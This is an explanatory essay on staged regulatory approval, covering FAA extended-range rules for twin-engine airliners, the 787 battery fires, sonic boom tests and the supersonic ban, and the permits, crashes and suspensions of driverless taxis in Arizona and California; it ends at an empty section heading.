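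Many pilots thought this was reckless. "No amount of testing can take the place of real life," said Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who led a passengers' association. Airbus, whose four-engine A340 did not need approval, also objected. Some evidence supported the critics. Two engine makers had already proposed skipping the service period, and both makers' engines had turned out worse than expected.

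The twin-engine Airbus A320 helped change the FAA's mind. Four months after it entered service, one of its engine types had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit for flying up to 180 minutes from an airport. But a single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours would produce that rate, and the engine type had only two shutdowns in its first two years. It had probably been reliable from the start, but the fleet was too small to show it.

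In 1994 the FAA set special conditions for the 777. Boeing had to show that its design avoided the faults behind past shutdowns and diversions on other planes. It also had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights, fly a complete aircraft through 1,000 more and fix any relevant problem before approval. The test programme included eight 180-minute diversions on one engine, which addressed one of the complaints in the 1987 review.

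The testing was too short to measure the failure rate. By 1995 the test planes had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even if no engine had failed, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 25 times the limit. The FAA was relying mainly on what engineers had learned from earlier engines.

In May 1995 the FAA approved the 777 for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, measured by flying time on one engine. European regulators began with 120 minutes and asked for up to 50,000 hours of service before allowing more. United Airlines, the first to fly the plane, also kept to 120 minutes for a few months to reassure its pilots. In 2003 one of its 777s lost the use of one engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

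### A thousand flights a day

In 1985 twins made fewer than 1,000 extended flights a month worldwide. By 2004 they made more than 1,000 a day, and the engine shutdown rate had fallen to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA had once thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, but by 2004 rates were 0.01 or lower. At 0.01, a twin would have a shutdown on about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights, according to Defense Daily. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no extended flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address.

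The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit for the better engines, but airlines also had financial reasons to improve them. In 1991, airline staff at a seminar estimated that an engine shutdown cost $850,000 on average, more than the roughly $639,000 a typical airliner earned in annual profit. The best evidence for the FAA's view is that United applied the stricter maintenance to its four-engine 747s, though the rules did not require it, and reported far fewer shutdowns.

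In 2007 the FAA wrote the system into its regulations and allowed some twins to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport if their engines had no more than 0.01 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 hours of operation. The FAA reasoned that a double failure was so unlikely at that rate that the limit should depend on other equipment, such as fire suppression. It also applied many of the rules to passenger planes with three or four engines when they flew beyond 180 minutes, because they too can catch fire or lose cabin pressure. A Boeing study had found that a four-engine jet that lost pressure in the middle of a 16-hour flight might not have enough fuel to reach either end.

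Their operators replied that 35 years of safe flying showed the new rules were unnecessary. The FAA answered that planes were now crossing more remote regions while some of the old emergency airfields were closing. The earlier safety record was therefore weaker evidence that the new routes were safe.

Nearly twenty years of extended flights had not ended opposition to letting twins go further. Learmount reported in *Plans face criticism from all over world* that Airbus, British pilots and an association of crash victims' families all objected to the proposal. Airbus was still selling a four-engine rival to the 777. But the American pilots' union, ALPA, had been wary in the 1980s and still helped to write both sets of guidance. Under the staged system, sceptics like these could negotiate for a lower rate, a longer trial or another generator instead of simply saying no. Parliament had offered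 motorists no such stages in 1896, though regulators would later use them for driverless cars.

### The batteries on the 787

The Boeing 787 entered service in September 2011 with approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston after one of its eight cells short-circuited and the heat spread to the others. Nine days later another 787's battery overheated on a domestic flight in Japan. Regulators grounded all fifty planes in service for about three months.

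The rate of engine shutdowns did not reveal the 787's battery problems, because the engines were not at fault. The 787 was the first Boeing jet to use large lithium-ion batteries, and engineers had very little experience with such batteries on airliners, compared with decades of experience with how new jet engines fail. There had been other warnings. In 2006 a prototype battery exploded in a laboratory, and the fire destroyed the building. The following year the pilots' union asked the FAA for stricter conditions on fire, fumes and overheating, but the agency decided that its existing proposal was adequate.

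DeSantis argues that the batteries should first have built up a record on flights that stayed near airports, as the early 767s did. The older rules would have required this, because an airline needed a year with a new plane before flying it 120 minutes from an airport, and another year before flying it 180. When the batteries failed, the 787 had been in service for about 15 months, so under those rules no airline could yet have taken it beyond 120 minutes without special permission. Neither failure occurred over an ocean. Boeing put the redesigned batteries in steel boxes that vent outside the aircraft, and Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its new twin-engine A350.

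## Supersonic flight over land

Regulators gave twin-engine airliners wider permission as their safety record grew. The first long public trial of supersonic flight, over Oklahoma City in 1964, instead gave opponents better evidence than they had before.

An aircraft pushes on the air around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound, known as Mach 1. An aircraft that flies faster outruns its own disturbances, which pile up into shock waves. On the way to the ground these usually merge into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so everyone living within miles of the route of a supersonic flight across America would hear it. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Even a 2 psf boom raises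 the air pressure by less than a thousandth, but it does so almost instantly.

### 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City

In 1964 the American government was planning a supersonic airliner, and the FAA wanted to know whether people living under its routes could tolerate the sonic booms. From 3 February to 30 July, Air Force jets, nearly all of them fighters, flew over Oklahoma City on a simulated airline schedule, producing eight booms a day.

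The agency had picked a friendly city, where the FAA and the Air Force were the area's largest employers, according to Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*. Critics objected, though, that the FAA had not consulted the local government. Jalopnik also quotes a newspaper report from that January that described the FAA as already convinced the booms would not be "prohibitive". The Chamber of Commerce hoped supersonic airliners would make the city a world trade centre, and the two local newspapers printed eleven editorials scolding people who complained, as Time reported.

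For *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965), interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times each. They presented the interview as a general survey about life in the area to avoid prompting complaints about the booms.

| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
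| February to mid-April | 1.13 psf | 37% | over 90% |
| Mid-April to mid-June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| Mid-June to late July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

Borsky correctly concluded that an "overwhelming majority" could learn to live with the booms, but the share who could not rose from under 10% to 27% in six months. It rose even though the city's residents had unusually good reasons to be tolerant and there were no booms at night.

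Borsky attributed the growing annoyance mainly to the stronger booms. If he was right, a quieter aircraft might solve the problem, but if people were instead growing tired of the booms, years of airline service would make it worse. The two explanations are hard to separate because strength and exposure rose together. But between the first two interviews the booms grew only 9% stronger, while the share of people who could not accept them roughly doubled. In a commentary printed with Borsky's report, an FAA official and the chairman of a scientific committee on sonic booms wrote that deliberately reducing the booms in July had no apparent effect on public reaction. They also mentioned organised opposition, which grew during the test.

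Fewer than 5% of residents called the FAA's complaint line, but the number of calls is a poor measure of how residents felt, because seven in ten did not know where to complain and only 4% saw a "very good" chance of doing anything about the booms.

Acceptance varied greatly with people's beliefs. Among those who thought that a supersonic airliner was essential to the country, that the local booms were necessary and that they did no damage, 92% could still accept the booms at the end, compared with 57% of those who believed the reverse. Better publicity might have helped, but annoyance may also have made people more willing to believe that the booms were cracking their walls.

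More than 40% of residents thought the booms had damaged their homes. Engineers watching the FAA's test houses found only hairline cracks in the paint, but 147 windows broke in the city's two tallest buildings during the first 14 weeks. Residents filed 4,530 damage claims. Grubb, Van Zandt and Bockholt (1967) report in *Report on Data Retrieval and Analysis of USAF Sonic Boom Claims Files* that the Air Force paid 6% of them, compared with up to 47% in other cities where it ran similar tests. They warn that the decisions were largely subjective, so the low rate does not prove that nearly all the claimants were wrong. Residents also resented the refusals. Oklahoma's Senator Mike Monroney, an early supporter of the airliner, turned against it after hundreds of angry letters.

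### A ban on speed

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land and coastal waters from 27 April 1973. NASA says opinion surveys in the cities under the test flights strongly influenced the ban, and the FAA now attributes it to public backlash against the tests. But the ban came nine years after the Oklahoma City tests, and in that time Congress passed an aircraft noise law and the environmental movement grew.

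Jalopnik's *Trump Lifts 52-Year Ban On Supersonic Flights With Executive Order* adds another motive for the ban, protecting American manufacturers from Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. The timing suggests this was not the original reason. The FAA proposed the ban in April 1970, when the government was still paying Boeing to develop an American rival, and Congress did not end that funding until 1971.

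The FAA reasoned in the Federal Register that anyone who wanted to fly supersonic had to show that it was acceptable, and that nobody could yet define an acceptable boom. Some commenters wanted a limit on the boom itself. The FAA replied that pilots could not know how strong their boom was on the ground but could read their speed.

The FAA allowed experiments in designated test areas, but it refused to let airlines use their regular routes as trial corridors, because the public would then bear the risk. The rule therefore prevented a repeat of the Oklahoma City tests. One commenter objected that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing whether it would be legal to fly. The FAA replied that the industry would have to weigh that risk itself.

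### Concorde in New York

Concorde could still use America's coastal airports under the ban, because it could slow below the speed of sound before reaching land. New Yorkers objected mainly to its engine noise at takeoff.

In February 1976 William Coleman, the US Secretary of Transportation, approved a 16-month trial of up to four Concorde flights a day at New York's Kennedy Airport and two at Dulles, near Washington. In March the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy, banned Concorde there because it wanted to study six months of flights at other airports first. Flights to Dulles began in May, but the Port Authority kept its ban after the six months ended.

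British Airways and Air France sued. In May 1977 a federal judge ruled that Coleman's approval overrode the local ban. An appeals court reversed that ruling in June, holding that an airport's owner could set its own noise rules if they were reasonable and did not discriminate. In August the judge found that the ban failed this test. The appeals court agreed in September, largely because the Port Authority had gone so long without setting a noise standard for Concorde to try to meet. In October the Supreme Court declined to keep the ban in force, and Concorde landed at Kennedy two days later.

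Concorde stayed within the airport's existing limit of 112 perceived noise decibels on its proving flights. This scale gives more weight to the frequencies people find most annoying. The pilots turned soon after takeoff and reduced power near houses, so the readings depended on careful flying as well as on the aircraft itself. Passenger service began on 22 November 1977.

The courts let Concorde into New York to stop the Port Authority from putting off the test, not because the aircraft had proved quiet there. The results then showed that Concorde could meet the noise limit, but the Port Authority had also worried about low-frequency vibration, which the limit did not measure well.

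Regular service also revealed a problem that the 1973 ban did not cover. People on the coast could hear booms that Concorde had made far out at sea, because the upper atmosphere bent some of the sound back down. In 1978 the FAA required supersonic aircraft flying to or from American airports to keep such booms from reaching the shore. Concorde flew to New York until 2003, and the ban over land was still in force when those flights ended.

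### Bending the boom away from the ground

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, wants to build an airliner called Overture that can fly faster than sound over land without anyone hearing a boom. It plans to use an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and air is usually warmer near the ground. As a shock wave descends, its lower part speeds up and pulls ahead, which bends the wave back towards the sky. In still air, the boom turns back before reaching the ground if the aircraft is flying more slowly than sound travels at ground level. The highest safe Mach number is therefore

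$$M_{\text{cutoff}} = \frac{\text{speed of sound at the ground}}{\text{speed of sound at the aircraft's altitude}}$$

The speed of sound rises with the square root of absolute temperature. When the air is 15°C at sea level and −56.5°C at cruising height, the limit is $\sqrt{288/217}$, or about Mach 1.15, which is roughly 760 mph. Ordinary airliners fly at 550 to 600 mph. Winds change the limit, and high ground lowers it because the air there is colder, to about Mach 1.13 over Denver on a standard day.

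On 28 January 2025 Boom's XB-1, a single-pilot test aircraft, broke the sound barrier three times over California's Mojave Desert and reached about Mach 1.12. The company announced that its ground microphones had picked up no audible boom. The FAA cites a later XB-1 flight, on 10 February, as the demonstration.

Boom stood to gain from the result, but NASA had already found the same effect. In 2012 its researchers flew a jet over a long line of microphones and measured the sound that remained when the sonic boom turned back. They heard a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise.

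XB-1 is one-third the size of the planned Overture, but the atmosphere bends the shock waves from both in the same way, so the basic effect should be the same. Overture would be heavier and make stronger shock waves, so the leftover rumble could be louder and any mistake would be worse. Flying slightly too fast brings the boom back, and near the cutoff speed the atmosphere can focus the boom and make it stronger than usual.

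XB-1 also made short runs in a test area where engineers could study the weather beforehand. An airline would need to forecast temperature and wind along thousands of miles every day and adjust each aircraft's speed as conditions changed. No one has yet shown that an airline can do this reliably.

### The order and the proposed rule

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency missed that deadline by almost seven months, announcing a proposal on 30 June 2026. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would let an aircraft exceed Mach 1 if its boom stayed at or below 0.11 psf on the ground, about a tenth of the average in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. An operator would have to show the FAA that it could meet the limit, but would not then need permission for each flight or route.

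The FAA still lacked the data to determine how much noise people will tolerate, so it set the proposed limit at the pressure at which NASA's tests and old recordings of Concorde suggested that people would hear at most a rumble. As Aerospace America points out, the limit applies to pressure rather than loudness or annoyance. It is still cautious, because it would forbid anything like the booms that people complained about in 1964.

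The FAA aims to finish this rule and another on takeoff and landing noise by mid-2027, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). Congress may also set deadlines. The House passed a bill in March 2026 requiring the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

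The government is therefore replacing the ban before any airliner has flown at supersonic speed over land without an audible boom. The FAA required twin-engine airliners to build up a record in stages, but for supersonic flight it expects flight tests by each operator, and later perhaps computer models, to be enough.

### How much XB-1 changed

XB-1 probably did more to help the FAA write the rule than to persuade politicians to want one. The agency must by law consider whether a noise standard is technologically practicable, and it could now cite a private company that had flown faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground.

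But the FAA had acknowledged as early as 1973 that supersonic flights without a boom on the ground might become possible. NASA's measurements were more than a decade old when the order came, and in 2018 Congress had told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic rules. The ban had still remained in place. NASA and American industry had been pushing for a change "for a very long time", the Stanford aeronautics professor Juan Alonso told KQ2.

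By 2025 industrial policy also favored ending the ban. The White House (2025) presented the order as a way for American companies to "dominate supersonic flight once again", and mentioned that United and American Airlines had committed to buying supersonic jets. Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* reports that Republicans in Congress had advanced a bill that May, arguing that America had to keep up with China, where the state-owned manufacturer Comac is developing a supersonic airliner. Jalopnik calls this race fabricated, and notes that Ted Budd, the senator who introduced a bill to lift the ban, represents North Carolina, where Boom has built its factory. Before drafting its proposal, the FAA held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations.

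The same politicians would probably have wanted to repeal the ban even if XB-1 had not flown. But the flight let them promise people on the ground that they would not hear a boom, which made repeal much easier to defend.

### Quieter booms and other objections

NASA is testing a different solution with its X-59, whose long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people should hear a soft thump instead of a bang. The aircraft first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet later that month. This solution would be valuable because it could allow quieter flight at Mach 1.4, which is well above the usual cutoff speed.

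NASA plans to fly the X-59 over several communities and ask residents what they think, as Borsky's interviewers did in 1964. The aircraft was still in flight testing in October 2026, and the FAA may well finish its rules before the surveys are complete. The proposed rule would ban even a soft thump above 0.11 psf, so the surveys matter more for whether regulators later relax that limit.

A quieter sonic boom would not address objections to the pollution from supersonic aircraft. A critic at the International Council on Clean Transportation, a think tank, told Inside Climate News in *Low Boom, High Pollution?* that such aircraft would either fail or succeed and "really harm the environment". On that view, a successful demonstration would make the problem worse because more airlines would buy the aircraft.

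## Driverless taxis in Arizona and California: permits, crashes and suspensions

Arizona allowed self-driving cars on its roads with almost no conditions, while California made companies earn permission in stages, as the FAA had with twin-engine airliners. Self-driving cars have since failed badly in both states. Each time, regulators mostly punished the company involved and left its rivals alone.

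### Open roads in Arizona

In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling Arizona's agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. Companies did not need a special permit there, while California required a test permit that cost $150. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber started picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars with a human at the wheel. It refused to apply for the permit, arguing that the law did not cover cars that needed constant supervision, much as some British motorists in 1895 had argued that their cars were not locomotives. After a week the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads".

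On 1 March 2018 Ducey issued a second order, which covered cars with nobody inside. A company had to state in writing that its cars met federal standards or had an exemption, would obey traffic law and would come to a safe stop if the system failed. The state did not test these claims.

### The death in Tempe

Seventeen days later, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

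The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. But Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

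The board listed the operator's distraction first among the causes. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, calling the police video of it disturbing. Uber had already stopped all testing. It closed its Arizona operation that May, returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

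Arizona suspended only Uber. The head of Waymo said within days that his company's cars would have handled the situation, but he was a competitor with an interest in saying so, and nobody could check the claim. The investigation later gave some support to treating Uber as a special case, since the company had disabled the car's emergency braking and had recently cut its test crews from two people to one. But Ducey acted before the investigators published any of this. He had also spent three years inviting the industry to Arizona, which gave him reasons unrelated to Uber's software to blame that company alone.

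### The first public service

Waymo began testing cars without drivers in Chandler, near Phoenix, in October 2017. In December 2018 it started charging for rides, at first with a safety driver in the car. On 8 October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the general public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. This was a full first working deployment, because customers could order a car and ride in it alone.

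Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, showed that driverless taxis were possible, but California did not let the company charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years after the Chandler service opened to the public. Chandler has wide, straight streets and very little rain, so California's regulator had good reason to ask for evidence from San Francisco, which has hills, fog and double-parked lorries.

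### California's two regulators

In California a robotaxi company needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether the car may be on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and ride-hailing companies, decides whether it may carry the public.

California's DMV had licensed tests with a safety driver since 2014. It first allowed driverless testing and commercial deployment on 2 April 2018, according to a California Assembly hearing paper (2026). That was 15 days after Herzberg's death, which evidently did not lead the state to delay.

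Waymo received the first driverless test permit that October. Hawkins (2018) reported that it would keep the cars to Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, an area that included its own headquarters, and would tell new communities before expanding. Its main rival was Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. Cruise started later but overtook Waymo:

| Permission for cars with no driver | Cruise | Waymo |
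|---|---|---|
| Test on public roads (DMV) | October 2020 | October 2018 |
| Carry passengers without charging (CPUC) | June 2021 | November 2022 |
| Operate commercially (DMV) | September 2021 | November 2022 |
| Charge passengers (CPUC) | June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco | August 2023 |

The permit stages let regulators see how the cars performed at lower risk before allowing riskier operation. But unlike the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns, they set no maximum failure rate that a company had to meet before advancing. The agencies had to judge each application, and companies and their opponents could dispute the decision.

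### The vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023, members of the public argued for more than six hours before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) over whether Cruise and Waymo should be allowed to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. The cars were already a familiar sight in the city. Blind and disabled passengers described the independence the cars gave them, and taxi drivers feared for their livelihoods.

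The most awkward evidence came from the fire department, which had recorded 55 occasions that year when a driverless car got in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. This objection rested on incidents during the deployment itself. Nobody could have made it with confidence from the record in Chandler or from the first few test cars in San Francisco.

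The commissioners approved the expansion by three votes to one. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in the technology's potential to make roads safer. The majority was therefore acting partly on a forecast, even though the cars had been operating in the commission's own city for years.

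The following evening up to ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed the stoppage on a music festival that had overloaded the mobile phone network. On 17 August a Cruise taxi with a passenger aboard collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV did not ask Waymo, which had won the same permission in the same vote, to reduce its fleet.

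### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, knocked her in front of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over and clear the lane, so it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

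A human driver had started the accident, and Cruise's staff were anxious for journalists to know this. They gave reporters a video that ended before the dragging. According to the DMV, the footage they showed DMV officials at a meeting the next day also ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and did not receive the full video until 13 October.

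Cruise said it had shown regulators everything. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had probably tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive the regulators, but it criticised an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

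A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Cruise's report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city.

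The two reasons are hard to separate because the same video revealed both the dragging and the omission. The DMV did leave the cars on the road while it believed that one had only hit a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended its permits, since a car that drives off with someone beneath it has a dangerous fault. But Cruise could then have offered a software fix, as it did in a recall of 950 cars that November. After the omission, officials had no good reason to trust what Cruise said about the fix. Much of California's system depends on what companies report about their own cars, so a regulator that can't trust those reports has little other evidence to use.

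Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff and about a quarter of its workforce. Its fines from the CPUC, the federal road safety agency and the prosecutors totalled about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Cruise resumed some driving with people at the wheel, but never carried passengers in driverless cars again. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The crash was therefore probably not the only reason, but more than a year without a driverless service had helped Cruise's competitors considerably.

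### Waymo's permissions after Cruise

California kept Waymo's permits in force throughout. On 1 March 2024, just over four months after suspending Cruise, the CPUC let Waymo extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, despite objections from local governments. That June, Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area that included San Diego and Sacramento.

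This might have been impossible if the public had reacted worse to the technology as a whole. Regulators may have decided that Waymo's cars were better, that Waymo was more honest, or that Cruise's fault was little evidence about software written by other engineers. The last reason would be partly reasonable, because the two companies had built their systems separately and there was no reason to expect a Waymo car to mistake the position of a person it had just hit. But both companies trained their software on past driving and used human help when it couldn't handle a situation, and both systems could fail in rare situations.

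San Francisco still had hundreds of driverless taxis after Cruise left, so the public did not have to get used to a new kind of car again. If Cruise had been the only operator there, its suspension would have ended the city's deployment.

Some of the response did apply to every company. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777, which lets police issue notices to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The DMV updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. Emergency officials can now electronically order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them to leave or stay away, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores such an order can have its permit restricted or suspended. This addresses the fire department's 2023 complaints fairly directly. Years of driving had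 shown that the problem was real, but solving it required a rule as well as better software.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions across the city. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

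Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. The company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the employees could not keep up.

Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. If a thousand cars each need a minute of help every two hours, about eight employees will be busy at a time. If a blackout means every car needs that help every five minutes instead, the company needs 200. It could run the service for months without noticing the shortage, because eight employees, or perhaps fifteen to be safe, would be enough on an ordinary day.

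Driverless taxis can fail together because they all wait for the same office to answer when they reach a junction where the traffic lights are out. Human drivers also behave badly at these junctions, but they do not depend on a single office. The FAA worried about the same weakness in twin-engine airliners, where one maintenance mistake could stop both engines. Much of a fleet can therefore fail at once even if its failure rate per mile is low.

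The CPUC and DMV made inquiries but did not restrict Waymo's permits. Nobody reported serious injuries, and the company stopped its service and publicly explained the fault within days. It promised to give the cars more information about power cuts so they could cross intersections with fewer requests for help. The blackout caused much more disruption than the North Beach stoppage that preceded the cut in Cruise's fleet, though a Cruise car had also hit a fire engine that week.

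### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Federal regulators were meanwhile looking at Waymo for other reasons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not license robotaxis, but it can investigate defects and press a company to recall its cars. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company can send to the whole fleet remotely.

In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the fix had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

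In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the injuries were minor. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations, but California did not change Waymo's permits. Waymo had reported the crash itself, and if its account is accurate, a careful human driver might not have avoided the crash either.

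The CPUC approved Waymo's next expansion while these investigations were open. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* says the company had to submit an updated passenger safety plan after the DMV approved the expansion in November 2025. The CPUC (2026) approved the request on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV. In early 2024, it had taken about six weeks to approve the expansion to Los Angeles. The stoppages and crashes may have slowed officials, but the new request also covered a different vehicle, the Ojai, and Waymo amended the request while it was pending. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the decision added Sacramento and San Diego as markets.

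### Off the freeways, twice

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. This made a large difference to passengers because some trips along the San Francisco Peninsula had taken 45 minutes to more than an hour on ordinary streets.

Waymo cars entered freeway lanes or ramps closed for roadworks in 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in April and May 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The company stopped its freeway rides nationwide in May and recalled the software in 3,871 cars in June. It said it had restricted the rides voluntarily and had itself told state and federal regulators about the problem. The cars started returning to freeways on 29 July, according to Holt's *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (2026).

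On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that workers could clear debris from a crash. In a video of the incident, an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

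On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quotes the DMV as calling these operations an "imminent hazard" because, "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions", the cars kept entering places where people and machines were at work. The order became public only on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it.

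These freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo called them "largely isolated". The company could also cite far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But that average covers all kinds of driving, and the danger to a road worker behind a line of cones comes from one particular mistake, driving into the closure. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a shared fault. Unlike a drunk driver, who is usually alone in missing the cones, any car running the same software is likely to make the same error at the same spot.

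Waymo's failed software fix probably mattered most. The thirteen incidents in the spring could have come from an ordinary defect in a new service, and the DMV had let Waymo return to the freeways after it changed its software. The incidents in November showed that the change had not solved the problem, which gave officials less reason to accept the company's next assurance. Unlike Cruise, which had lost their trust by withholding information, Waymo seems to have been open about the roadworks, but it had still told officials that the problem was under control when it was not.

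The DMV's order was much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo could continue on ordinary streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week, and other companies' permits did not change. The order may have been narrower because Waymo was candid and no one was injured. The type of fault may also have mattered, because officials could remove the danger by keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, whereas a Cruise car could have dragged someone on any street in the city.

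Waymo then also paused its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The cars there had much the same software, and continuing would have been hard to explain if one of them had then killed a road worker. A strict regulator in one state can therefore affect service in a permissive one, as it did when passengers in Arizona lost their freeway rides without any decision by the state.

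On 19 November Waymo filed two more federal recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned police directing traffic by hand and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

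### Getting back on

To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The reported conditions do not include a target failure rate, and the DMV has not given a timetable.

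A numerical standard would help both sides, but showing that the cars meet it could take a while. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars get fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. Three cars arriving at the same closure should count as closer to one encounter than three. If engineers change the software after a mistake, the earlier encounters become weaker evidence about the new version.

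Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that some of this evidence can come from simulation and closed tracks, and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. In effect, the company has gone back to the first of California's stages for freeways, while it carries paying passengers on other roads.

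## What the driverless safety record proves

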